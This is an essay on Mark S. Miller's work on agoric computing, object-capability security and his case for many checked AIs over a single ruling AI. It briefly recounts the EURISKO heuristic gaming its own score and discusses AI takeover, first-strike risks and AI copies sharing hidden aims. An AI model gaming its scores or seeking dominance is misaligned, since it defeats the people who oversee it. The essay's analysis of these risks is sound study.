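# Mark S. Miller on object capabilities and decentralized approaches to AI safety

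## Markets inside computers: the papers with Eric Drexler, to 1988

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who designs software that lets parties who do not trust each other cooperate safely. From 1979 he worked on Project Xanadu, an early plan for a worldwide library of linked documents. Its originator, Ted Nelson, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Miller was its "chief architect". According to Wikipedia's *Mark S. Miller*, he earned a degree from Yale in 1980 and a doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2006, and worked at Hewlett-Packard and at Xerox PARC, Xerox's Palo Alto research laboratory. His profile on the conference site Researchr, *Mark Miller*, also lists him as a research scientist at Google, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit for emerging technologies) and a founder of Agoric, a smart-contract company where he is chief scientist. This work led him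 to argue that advanced AI systems should join a civilization of many agents who check each other, on secure computers, and that nobody should try to build one aligned AI that rules.

The argument grew out of three papers that Miller wrote with K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, and published in 1988 in *The Ecology of Computation*, edited by the physicist Bernardo Huberman. The papers are about how programs with different authors and owners could share computers and sell services to each other, not about AI safety. Miller and Drexler's answer depends on a particular approach to computer security.

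### Capabilities and the confused deputy

In programming, an object is a bundle of data and the procedures that work on it. Encapsulation means that code outside the object cannot read or change the data directly. It can only send the object a message, which the object's own procedures handle. To send a message, code needs a reference to the object. If the language makes references unforgeable, so that no code can produce one by guessing, then a reference is a capability, which both names the object and carries the right to use it.

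Mainstream operating systems instead keep an access control list for each file, naming the users who may read or change it. When a program tries to open the file, the system checks which user is running the program. Chip Morningstar's *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) illustrates the problem with a word processor. The user picks one document, but the program receives only the document's name and could pass the system any other name instead. It can therefore erase or encrypt everything the user owns. Power that a program has because of who runs it, rather than because someone granted it for the task, is called ambient authority. Under capabilities, the system would open the chosen document itself and give the program a reference to that one file. The user would click in the same places, but a malicious word processor could ruin only that document.

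Ambient authority can do damage even when no program is malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) at the timesharing company Tymshare, around 1977. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the operators and the customer but could not indicate which authority it was using for which job.

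The obvious fixes solve only part of the problem. If the compiler rejects the name of the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory are still exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors". With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a reference to the output file. A customer without a reference to the billing file cannot pass that file to the compiler.

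The idea goes back at least to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Miller's version descends from two operating systems, Hardy's KeyKOS and the later EROS, which Jonathan Shapiro based on the KeyKOS design. Hardy worked for the company that sold KeyKOS, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He had feared that capabilities would take up too much storage, but he reported that his systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because one mechanism replaced several.

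### Property and prices for programs

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler treated encapsulation as a form of property. The first programs were small enough for one person to plan. As programs grew, one part would change shared data in ways that the programmer of another part had not expected. Object-oriented programming dealt with this by giving each object data that only its own code could access. The economist Friedrich Hayek had justified private property in much the same way. He argued that people with a protected sphere can plan using what they know locally, without fear that others will upset their plans. On this view, computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights".

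Strangers' programs need complete protection from one another, and capabilities provide it. An object can access another only if it received a reference from its own creator at the start, received one in a message from an object that already held it, or created the other object itself. A secure layer added on top of an insecure system cannot provide this protection, because security requires limiting what programs can do, and the new layer does not limit the system beneath it. Programs inside the layer would be safe from each other, but any program outside could bypass the layer and overwrite everything, including the layer itself.

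Miller and Drexler then extended ownership from data to processor time and storage. In an agoric system (from *agora*, Greek for a marketplace), programs buy and sell computing resources and services from each other. Machine owners charge the objects that run on their machines. Each object passes its costs, perhaps with a royalty for its author, on to whichever object requested its services, and the human user at the end of the chain pays the total. When the user also owns the machine, the money circulates back to the user, and its purpose is to provide information through prices.

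Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies here. Thousands of programmers each know something about what their own programs need and how urgently, and no central scheduler could collect it all. A price condenses that knowledge into one number. Suppose an object must either store a result or recompute it for each request. It should store the result if storage costs less than the rate of requests times the cost of recomputing. If storage costs 2 cents an hour and a computation costs 1 cent, results requested more than twice an hour are worth storing. If other programs bid storage up to 4 cents an hour, the threshold rises to four requests an hour and the object frees the space used by less useful results, even though nothing in its code refers to those programs or their needs.

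Miller and Drexler wanted markets in only some parts of a system. Ronald Coase had explained the existence of firms by the cost of negotiating and keeping accounts, and they expected the same cost to lead small objects to form "firms" that were centrally directed inside and traded only with outsiders. They also had to answer the objection that programs were too simple to trade, and they had some evidence against it, though not much. In laboratory markets, people who could make only bids and acceptances, and who knew nothing of each other's preferences, quickly converged on the prices that are best in theory. Spencer Star had obtained comparable efficiency from simple trading programs.

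Miller and Drexler disagreed more sharply with Thomas Malone, whose Enterprise system already distributed tasks among workstations by a kind of bidding. Malone thought programmers could simply write programs that don't cheat. Miller and Drexler replied that this works inside something like a single firm. In an open network, they argued, programs have authors with opposed interests, and some programs may come from an automatic search that keeps whatever succeeds in the market.

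### Auctions for time, rent for storage

If a computer sells each slice of processor time to the highest bidder, a waiting program cannot find out that its bid is too low and raise it, because it is not running. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) compared this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd" and proposed raising the bids automatically. A task places its bid on one of several "escalators", each of which raises bids at a fixed rate. The processor runs the task with the highest current bid and charges it the second-highest bid, which removes any advantage from guessing what rivals will bid.

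In one example, 24 tasks bid for time on a shared processor, and each task's bid restarts from zero after it runs. Four urgent tasks are on an escalator that raises each bid by 5 cents per time slice, and twenty ordinary tasks are on one that raises each bid by 1 cent. Together the bids grow by 4 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 40 cents per slice. One winning bid leaves the auction each slice, so the price settles near 40 cents. An urgent task takes 40/5 = 8 slices to reach that price and gets about one slice in eight, while an ordinary task takes 40 slices and gets about one in forty. In general, a task's share is roughly R/P, where R is the rate at which its bid rises and P is the price. Every task whose bid keeps rising eventually runs. If two of the urgent tasks finish, the price drops to about 30 cents, the ordinary tasks wait about 30 slices, and a task with a fixed bid of 35 cents, which could not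 run before, can now run.

Storage posed a different problem, because programs leave behind data that nothing uses any more, and a system has to find and delete it. This is routine on one machine. But three objects on the machines of three companies might each refer to the next in a ring, with nothing outside the ring using any of them. Each company can see that something refers to its object, so none of them deletes its object. Moving all three objects onto one machine would reveal the ring, but it would also put one company's data on another company's computer.

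Drexler and Miller proposed charging objects rent for storage. An object pays its rent from usage fees, or from retainers that it charges the objects that refer to it. Suppose three objects, each on a different company's machine, refer to one another in a ring, and nothing outside the ring uses or refers to them. Retainers only move money among the three, while rent takes it out. If they hold 30 cents between them and each owes 1 cent per period, the money runs out after ten periods. Each company then removes the object on its own machine without inspecting the other machines.

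This scheme was less finished than the auction. When several clients depend on one object, each has a reason to let the others pay the retainer. Drexler and Miller proposed adding a surcharge to later use and distributing it as dividends to the clients that had paid. They conceded that an emergency request for rent money could, in bad conditions, arrive too late to stop an eviction, so the system would sometimes delete data that somebody needed.

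### Parasites, trade and a civilization in a box

All of this assumes that programs built to pursue their own revenue will mostly end up helping each other. Miller and Drexler (1988) gave their reasons for expecting this in *Comparative Ecology*, starting from Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In each round, two programs either cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1; a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The winning program, TIT FOR TAT, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Over 200 rounds, two such players earn 600 points each, while two constant defectors earn 200 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 204 and TIT FOR TAT 199. With these scores, TIT FOR TAT spreads through a population of defectors once it makes up more than one player in 397.

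Which strategies succeed, however, depends on the rules. In nature an animal can take what it needs by force, so evolution favors teeth and armor, and even trees grow trunks to escape each other's shade. In an idealized market nobody can take goods by force, so the only way to get them is to offer their owner something better. Producers still compete, but for the chance to cooperate with customers, and unforgeable trademarks let customers avoid producers who cheated before.

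This comparison depends heavily on the idealization. Theft persists in human markets despite the police, but Miller and Drexler expected encapsulation to rule it out in computational markets, as physics rules out travel faster than light. They granted that fraud, monopolies and slumps would remain, as would public goods, which benefit people who do not pay for them. They wrote that many of their points were hypotheses for someone to test.

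Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had already shown how a system without such rules can go wrong. It contained heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which judged and altered others. Each had a score for "interestingness" that determined its share of processing time. One heuristic reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of whatever other heuristics scored well. Lenat limited the problem by freezing some of the judging heuristics, which also kept them from improving. Miller and Drexler blamed a score that the judges could create from nothing, and proposed a currency that the system conserves. Heuristics would pay for processing and for each other's services, so a group of heuristics that only rewarded itself would run out of money, like the ring of unused data, unless somebody outside paid for its results. This deals with self-awarded credit but not with a heuristic that deceives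 the outside payer, because that is fraud, which they had left largely to the wariness of buyers.

The same paper describes a thought experiment to which Miller later returned. Problems are passed through a window into a box, and rewards are offered for solutions. A box of algae and fish will "solve" very little beyond turning light into chemical energy. A box containing an intelligent person solves a much broader range of problems, and one containing an industrial civilization solves a vastly broader range still. *Markets and Computation* also takes speed and efficiency into account and concludes that human society is arguably the most intelligent system known, although it has no single will and, as a whole, typically no goals. A market of programs would then be a "societal approach to artificial intelligence". The thought experiment makes it plausible that great problem-solving ability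 need not belong to a single agent. It gives weaker support to the idea that simple programs joined by prices would become intelligent, since the civilization in the box already contains intelligent people. Miller's later case against a single ruling AI starts from this picture of civilization as a superintelligence.

### The Spawn experiment

Huberman's group at Xerox PARC put part of the idea into practice. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) described a system that sold the idle time of networked workstations. Each idle machine held a second-price auction. An application received money at a steady rate and divided it among its subtasks, which bid for time on nearby machines and could use their share to start further subtasks. A computation therefore spread out when prices were low and shrank when they rose. The test programs were Monte Carlo simulations, which average the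 results of many random trials and are easy to split up.

Spawn worked reasonably well. The machines did about 90% of the work they would have done without its overhead. Applications got processing time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three applications with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 got processing time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. When an urgent task with 70% of the money entered a busy network of six machines, it got about 60% of the processing time.

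The auctions were Spawn's weak point. Waldspurger and colleagues examined one auction with three bidders whose bids grew by $1, $2 and $3 per round, as on Drexler and Miller's escalators. The average price was $6, as expected, but individual prices swung between $3 and $8. Every bid also required messages back and forth. They proposed dropping the auction and dividing time directly in proportion to funding, which yields the intended shares at once, with a stable price. If so, the auction adds little, at least where everyone wants the same resource. Spawn was also not secure and had no protection against users who forged currency. It tested prices among colleagues and did not address the distrust between strangers that agoric systems were meant to handle.

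In 1988 Miller and Drexler gave several reasons why nobody had yet built such systems. Better programming tools let one person, or a few who trusted each other, build ever larger programs, so there was no pressing need for them. In small systems, the overhead of accounting outweighed the benefits of trade. Research networks were mostly nonprofit, and people who wrote useful software there were already rewarded with reputation. *Markets and Computation* also lists technical gaps. No language for open systems yet let programs own and trade processor time. Charging per use required hardware that could stop people from copying the software, such as sealed boxes that would wipe their memory if tampered with. The Spawn results suggest another reason, originally Coase's, which is that an administrator inside a single organization can allocate machine time with less overhead than an auction.

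Followers of Hayek received the economics more warmly. In 1990, Don Lavoie, an economist at George Mason University, and his students Howard Baetjer and Bill Tulloh wrote about a circle of "High-Tech Hayekians" who worked on both software and the theory of markets. Tulloh later wrote about computer security with Miller, according to Agoric's list of papers. Miller went to work on the secure foundation that Spawn had lacked, which led to the programming language E.

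## Object-capability security: from electronic rights to JavaScript, 1989 to 2018

The language E started at Electric Communities, a company that built online virtual worlds and released E as open source when its business plans changed. Players own things, and some of them will cheat, so E had to let strangers' programs hold and trade property across a network. Miller and his collaborators called such property electronic rights. Over the next two decades they turned the ideas behind KeyKOS and the 1988 papers into an explicit model, defended it against researchers who thought it unworkable, and brought much of it to JavaScript.

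### How references spread

*Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) presented E to cryptographers. The paper is often called the "Ode", after its original filename, ode.pdf. Its central diagram, the Granovetter diagram, shows three objects, which by convention have human names. Alice holds references to Bob and Carol, but Bob has no reference to Carol. Alice sends Bob a message containing her reference to Carol, and from then on Bob can send messages to Carol too. The diagram is named after the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who studied how people meet through those they already know.

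Alice's step is one of the three ways of getting a reference that Miller and Drexler described in 1988. In his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller called it introduction, and he named the other two endowment (by an object's creator) and parenthood (creating the other object). He added initial conditions, for references that already exist when the system starts, and these four are the only ways to get a reference.

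Miller's slogan for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can connect them. Anyone who wants to know what a program could damage can trace where its references lead.

### A payment of 10

The best-known example of the model is a small money system. Carol owns a mint, an object that issues one currency. Each of the mint's purses is an object with a balance. Anyone who holds a reference to a purse can read its balance, create a new empty purse of the same currency, or move money from that purse into another. Suppose Alice's purse holds 100, Bob's holds 0, and Alice wants to pay Bob 10.

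Alice creates an empty purse and moves 10 into it, which leaves 90 in her main purse. She sends Bob a reference to the new purse in a message. Bob moves the 10 into his own purse, so the three balances are 90, 0 and 10. Alice needs the extra purse because a reference to her main one would let Bob take all 100. Bob should move the money before he delivers anything, because Alice still holds a reference to the payment purse and could empty it.

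Each mint has a matched pair of objects called a sealer and an unsealer. The sealer puts an object into a box that only the matching unsealer can open. In the version of the program that the developer dckc posted on GitHub, every purse contains a small procedure that lowers its balance, and gives it out only in a sealed box. When Bob deposits the 10, his purse gets the box from the payment purse, opens it with the mint's unsealer, runs the procedure to subtract 10 from the payment purse, and only then adds 10 to its own balance.

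If Alice writes a fake purse that reports a balance of a million, it cannot produce a box that Carol's unsealer will open, so the deposit fails before Bob's balance changes. Alice cannot overspend from a real purse either, because the procedure accepts only amounts between zero and the current balance. Bob cannot spend Alice's remaining 90, because nobody gave him a reference to the purse that holds it. Both must trust Carol, who can create as much of her currency as she likes.

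Nothing in this example makes Bob deliver what Alice paid for. Enforcing that requires a smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. Miller and colleagues wrote one for a covered call option, in which the seller sets shares aside in advance and the holder has the right to buy them at a fixed price until a deadline. The contract coordinates five parties who do not trust each other. Its code contains no cryptography because E's network protocol supplies it. Until then, each new kind of contract had in effect required a new cryptographic protocol, which Miller and colleagues argued was too hard and expensive to design every time.

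Programmers still use the design. Agoric's *Purses and Payments* adds a "deposit facet", a reference that lets anyone pay into a purse but not withdraw from it or see its balance. The purse's owner can publish this reference.

In "Computer Security as the Future of Law", a 1997 talk, and "The Digital Path", a 2003 essay with Marc Stiegler, Miller also argued that code of this kind could serve some of the functions of contract and property law where courts are weak. People in poor countries could then make deals with distant strangers without relying on a local judge. The argument works best for assets that exist inside computers, since a program that transfers the title to a house cannot remove the occupant.

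### Three myths about capabilities

Many security researchers believed that capabilities had well-known defects. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered three of these beliefs.

Miller and colleagues rejected the "equivalence myth", the claim that capabilities and access control lists are the same thing in different notation. Textbooks draw a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. An access list is a column of this table and a list of capabilities is a row, so they seem to contain the same information. But the table shows permissions at only one moment and omits the rules for changing them. It also omits how a program refers to a file. With access lists, the program gives a name and the system checks permission separately, which is what confused Hardy's compiler. Access lists also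 need a stable name for everyone who might appear on them. That is manageable for a company's employees but not for thousands of program instances that each exist for a second, so in practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a user starts gets the same rights.

In the Granovetter diagram, Alice can pass Carol to Bob only if she holds a reference to Bob, so it is possible to stop capabilities from spreading. The belief that it is impossible is called the "confinement myth", and Earl Boebert had persuaded many people of it with a 1984 argument. Suppose Alice has low clearance and may write to a low-security file, while Bob has high clearance and may read that file but not write to it. Alice stores her own write capability in the file. Bob reads the file, gets the capability, and can now leak high-security information downwards. Miller and colleagues agreed that this attack works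 in systems where a capability is just a string of bits, because anything that carries data then also carries capabilities. Most capability systems keep data and capabilities separate, so Bob can read the file's text without getting any references from it.

The "irrevocability myth" is the belief that nobody can take back access once they have granted it. This is literally true, since Bob keeps any reference he receives. But in 1974 David Redell had described a way for Alice to give Bob access to Carol that she can later revoke. Alice creates a forwarder, which passes every message to Carol, and a switch that turns the forwarder off. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob uses the forwarder as though it were Carol until Alice turns it off, after which it is useless to him. If Bob has passed the forwarder to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

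Miller and colleagues blamed the confusion partly on the common comparison of capabilities to keys. People can copy a key and hand it to anyone, and a key cannot forward messages, so the beliefs about confinement and revocation are true of keys. Miller was still using the paper's classification of access-control models in March 2026, in the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems*.

The reply to Boebert is weaker across a network. E can write a reference as a web-style address, which someone can send by email or read over the telephone. Two hostile machines that can exchange any data can therefore exchange capabilities. Miller acknowledged that mutually suspicious machines cannot enforce several of the model's properties on each other, and described the distributed system as islands of object capabilities in a cryptographic sea.

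### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro traced the dispute over revocation to a failure to distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are what it can do directly to the objects it can reach. Its authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs. If Alice may read the password file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission.

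When Alice switches off her forwarder, Bob can no longer affect Carol, but no permission changes. He never had permission to use Carol, and he still has permission to use the forwarder. Researchers who tracked only permissions therefore concluded that Alice had revoked nothing. Tracking only permissions can also mislead an investigator. One proposal was to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object, but if that object were Carol, a list of permissions would have omitted Bob even while he was using her every day.

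Authority is harder to calculate, because it depends on what programs do as well as on who holds which reference. The cautious method is to assume that every program is hostile. Under that assumption, the forwarder might give Bob a direct reference to Carol, so Alice can conclude only that Bob's access "may" become permanent. She can learn more by reading the forwarder, which is about a dozen lines long. Miller and Shapiro proposed relying on the known behavior of a few small programs like this one and assuming that all others are hostile.

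Their method depends on those few programs being correct, and it covers only influence that passes through messages. Miller and Shapiro deliberately left out covert channels, through which a confined program might still leak a secret to another program, for example by varying how long its calculations take.

### Access at the wrong moment

Limiting who can reach an object may not be enough if they can reach it in the middle of another operation. Suppose two threads, which are sequences of instructions running at the same time, each withdraw 10 from an account of 100. Both read the balance as 100, compute 90, and write 90. The threads have withdrawn 20, but the balance has fallen by only 10. The usual remedy is a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. But if one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, both wait forever. A hostile program could also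 deliberately make other threads wait forever by taking a lock they need and never releasing it.

Miller argued that access control and concurrency control are two parts of one problem. Access control limits which programs can affect which objects, and concurrency control limits when they can do so. Both should allow the interactions needed for cooperation and prevent destructive ones. Since objects affect each other only through references, a language can enforce both limits by restricting what a reference can do.

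Much of E's solution came from E. Dean Tribble, who led the design of an earlier language called Joule and wrote "Concurrency Among Strangers" (2005) with Miller and Shapiro. E groups objects into "vats". Each vat runs an event loop, in which a single thread takes messages from a queue and finishes handling one before starting the next. No other thread can change the vat's objects halfway through, so programmers need no locks. An object can call another in the same vat and wait for the answer. If the other object is in a different vat, the caller can only send it a message, and immediately gets back a promise that stands in for the eventual result. If the other machine crashes, the promise "breaks" and the program can react.

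Promises also save time. Suppose a program in New York needs a machine in Tokyo to perform three steps, each using the result of the one before, and a round trip takes 200 milliseconds. Waiting for each answer before sending the next request would add 600 milliseconds of network delay. In E, the program can send all three requests at once, addressing the second to the promise for the first result and the third to the promise for the second, which cuts the network delay to about 200 milliseconds.

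The order of messages shows why Miller wanted a single theory. Suppose Alice tells Carol to stop accepting orders and then gives Bob a reference to Carol. Bob's message might arrive before Alice's, while Carol is still accepting orders, which Alice meant to prevent. Many systems guarantee that messages from one sender arrive in order, but that does not help here because Alice and Bob are different senders. Causal order, a stronger standard guarantee, would solve the problem, but machines that distrust each other cannot enforce it by cryptography alone. Miller's compromise was to have the reference deliver Bob's messages only after any that Alice had sent through it before giving it to him.

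A 2016 theft on the Ethereum blockchain showed how closely timing and security are connected. An attacker took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO by calling its withdrawal function again before the first call had updated the balance. In E, a message from another vat would have waited until the first withdrawal was complete. A direct call within one vat could cause the same problem, so E programmers have to send messages to objects they distrust instead of calling them directly. E programs can also get stuck waiting for promises that depend on each other.

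### Why security cannot come afterwards

In "The Structure of Authority" (2004), Miller, Bill Tulloh and Shapiro argued that security is not a separable concern, meaning that nobody can write a program first and secure it later. Miller's dissertation makes the same case with two ways of copying a file on Unix:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` version, the program receives two file names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, the least authority it needs is access to all of the user's files. In the `cat` version, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. The result for the user is the same. An administrator cannot restrict `cp` much afterwards without breaking it, because it receives file names and needs broad access to open them.

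Miller's other example is the card game Solitaire, which can read the user's email and sell the interesting parts if it runs as an ordinary application. It is harmless as a web applet, but then it cannot save a score. A fixed list of permissions helps only if someone can predict what the program will need. Stiegler built CapDesk, a desktop written in E, to give each program authority as the user's actions called for it, as in Morningstar's word-processor example.

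The same discipline can apply inside programs. If a desktop gives a program a tenth of the user's authority, and the program gives each of its modules a tenth of its own, an attacker who takes over one module gets a hundredth of the user's authority.

The claim is too strong if it means that measures added later do nothing. Administrators routinely put old programs in sandboxes, and Stiegler himself helped build Polaris, which limited the damage that unmodified Windows programs could do. Miller's dissertation also allows for managing older software step by step. But such measures cannot easily divide authority inside a program whose author never separated its parts.

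### Reviews and proofs

In 2002, David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, and Tribble reviewed the security of E, CapDesk and a web browser called the DarpaBrowser, with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The browser was designed to test confinement, on the assumption that the component drawing the web page might be malicious. They found exploitable holes, including some in the "taming" of Java's libraries, which meant hiding functions that would give E programs too much power. They considered the architecture promising and most of the holes fixable mistakes.

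This is useful evidence, but the reviewers were not hostile outsiders. Tribble had worked with Miller for years. According to a footnote in a paper by Miller and colleagues, Wagner had thought access lists and capabilities were roughly equivalent until one of the group convinced him otherwise. CapDesk also never had enough users to attract serious attackers. Miller, who had worked at Combex, thanked the company and Henry Boreen in his dissertation for investing in these ideas, and wrote that he still hoped to see the investment pay off.

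Formal proofs came later. In "Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns" (2017), David Swasey, Deepak Garg and Derek Dreyer developed a logic for proving that a program's private data stays intact whatever untrusted code the program is linked with. They used it to verify several standard patterns, including sealed boxes and the revocable forwarder, and checked all the proofs by computer. The proofs show that the patterns can work in principle, but they concern a small model language. They would not have caught the taming errors in the DarpaBrowser, which arose in the interface between E and a large existing library.

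### JavaScript

JavaScript had the same difficulty on a larger scale. A web page may run scripts from third parties such as advertisers, and by default all the scripts on the page share the same built-in objects. One script can replace the standard function for sorting lists and then read everything that other scripts sort. Miller and Shapiro had similarly excluded Java and Smalltalk from the object-capability model because objects in those languages can affect each other through shared variables without holding references to each other.

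At Google, Miller and colleagues built Caja, which they described in 2008. Caja translated third-party scripts into a restricted form with added checks before a web page ran them. Google used Caja in products such as Google Sites, but archived the project in 2021, after it had fallen behind web security research and people had reported several vulnerabilities.

Miller meanwhile worked on the language itself, as a member of TC39, the committee that sets the JavaScript standard. The 2009 edition added a strict mode, which stops outside code from accessing a function's private variables, and a way to freeze objects so that nobody can change them. The 2015 edition added promises, which owe much to E, and proxies, which Miller designed with Tom Van Cutsem. A proxy can intercept any operation on an object, so a programmer can write one revocable forwarder that works for every kind of object.

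With these additions, a restricted form of JavaScript called SES, later renamed Hardened JavaScript, did not need most of Caja's translation. SES first freezes the shared built-in objects, then runs each piece of untrusted code with only the references the host program passes to it. Code given only a reference to one box on a page can draw in that box but cannot read the rest of the page or use the network.

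In 2018 Miller, Tribble, Tulloh and the programmer Brian Warner founded Agoric to run smart contracts written in this kind of JavaScript. That November Agoric's Kate Sills published "POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident" (POLA is the principle of least authority). An attacker had gained control of event-stream, a popular package for handling streams of data, and used it to deliver code that stole from users of a bitcoin wallet. A package that only processes streams doesn't need the wallet's keys or a network connection, so under least authority the malicious code could not have read the keys or sent them out. To get that protection, though, the wallet's developers would have had to load their packages under something like SES, which hardly anyone did in 2018.

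## The case against a single ruling AI, 2016 to 2025

In his work on AI safety, Miller again asks who should be able to do what to whom, this time about machines that may be cleverer than their owners. He took up the subject after reading *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first AI to surpass humans might improve so fast that it gained control of the world. Bostrom calls a power with no effective rival a singleton. If one is coming, safety depends on giving it the right goals beforehand. In a 2024 talk, Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller said this had struck him as a "very totalitarian view of the future".

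He worked out an alternative with Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, and Allison Duettmann, now its chief executive. It appeared in a conference paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, and then in a 2022 book, Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*. The book's online chapters have changed since 2022 but carry no revision dates. A simplified version, Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), followed. The argument runs roughly like this:

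1. Civilization as a whole is already a superintelligence. It solves far more problems than any person can, and it has no goal of its own.
2. It serves human interests fairly well, because most dealings within it are voluntary and people rarely agree to a deal unless they expect to gain.
3. Governments and companies are superintelligences too, and civilization has survived them.
4. Anyone designing an AI to rule would have to settle what people ought to want, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years.
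5. If one party seemed about to take over the world with AI, its rivals would have a reason to attack first.

Miller and his co-authors conclude that advanced AIs should enter civilization as many agents with different owners and goals, none able to dominate the rest.

### How well the premises hold

The claim about civilization relies on Miller and Drexler's box thought experiment, which measures intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve. The economist Glen Weyl separately reached a similar view. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he described religions, governments and companies as superintelligent because they let large communities achieve what individuals could not.

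Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI since the early 2000s, objects that organizations are no faster than a single human at steps that people can't divide up. He and Miller discussed an example from chess in 2025. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. But two years earlier he had lost to Deep Blue, a computer that IBM's engineers built with help from grandmasters. Civilization could beat Kasparov when specialists divided the work well, but they did it by building a machine that played better than any of them, which is also what worries Yudkowsky.

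A Pareto-preferred change makes someone better off and no one worse off. If Alice values her bicycle at $30, Bob values it at $80, and she sells it to him for $50, she gains $20 and he gains $30. Peterson and colleagues argued that many such deals give civilization a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions, as a plant grows toward light. Civilization has no utility function, a single score that it tries to maximize. They added the word "imperfectly" several times, which was necessary because a deal that benefits both parties can harm others. For example, if a deal between a factory and its customer fills the neighbors' air with smoke, the change is not Pareto-preferred, even though both parties gain.

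Miller has become less positive about institutions. In 2017 he and his co-authors wrote that civilization's stability had survived many interacting superintelligences "largely successfully". In the Foresight Institute talk he said that until a few hundred years ago large institutions were mostly tools of "terrible oppression". He credited the improvement to inventions like the separation of powers, individual rights and double-entry bookkeeping. The later account is better history, but it weakens the premise, since people suffered under badly aligned institutions for thousands of years before finding remedies.

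The point about moral philosophy is not quite fair to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both looked for ways to avoid writing down a complete theory of the good. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Part of the difficulty remains, because the designers would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. Miller said in the 2024 talk that he was exaggerating their view for clarity. Yudkowsky also no longer proposes that anybody build such an AI soon. His co-author Nate Soares argued for an international ban on research toward superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025).

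The 2017 paper raises the danger of a first strike as a problem with advanced nanotechnology. The book's AI chapter, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, extends it to AI. Suppose a country rates permanent conquest by a rival as a loss of 100 and a war now as a loss of 20. It does better to attack once it thinks the chance of conquest is above 20%. The rival can do the same calculation, and so has a reason to strike first. This danger exists even if the AI doesn't work, as long as a country with missiles believes it will.

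This is the most original of the premises, and it is a good reason not to announce a plan for world domination, even a benevolent one. But it doesn't favor many AIs as clearly as Miller suggests. Several powers racing each other would have the same fears as long as one of them might pull ahead. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang even hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to pull ahead.

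### From one AI to many

In 2017, Miller and his co-authors agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a slow one. They argued that if people can shape what the first superhuman AI does, they can also stop it from taking over, and that they should use that ability to deploy the breakthrough as many "non-coercive entities" that serve different parties.

This does not follow. Making an AI reliably non-coercive is an alignment problem, and copying the AI does not solve it. If the original has hidden aims, its copies will have them too. The developer would also have to be willing to share the AI, and a company or government that could control it would have an obvious reason to keep it to itself.

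A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Keeping an AI within limits may be easier than giving it perfect goals, so a developer with imperfect control should use that control to set limits. A world with many AIs may also arise without anyone choosing it. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argued that hardware constraints, diminishing returns to intelligence and small gaps between competitors make it unlikely that one AI will leave all its rivals behind. If so, Miller doesn't need the 2017 argument, though he still has to show that the AIs would restrain each other.

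Eric Drexler, Miller's co-author from 1988, reached a similar view by a different route. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019) he proposed that AI could become superhuman at every task, including AI research, as a growing collection of services. Each service would do a bounded job with bounded resources, and none would need long-term goals of its own. The book adopts much of this proposal. But Drexler's approach is safer partly because the services have such limited goals, while Miller would accept agents with almost any goals. According to *Welcome New Players*, we needn't worry about the goals of future intelligences as long as they can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation. Safety then depends almost entirely on the rules and on whatever enforces them.

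### Madison's method

The model for those rules is the US Constitution. James Madison and his colleagues had to build a powerful institution from people they did not trust. They gave officials limited powers and set the branches of government against each other, accepting that the government would work more slowly. Peterson and colleagues called this "depessimizing", meaning that the aim was to avoid tyranny rather than to find the best possible government. They observed that the Constitution had kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years.

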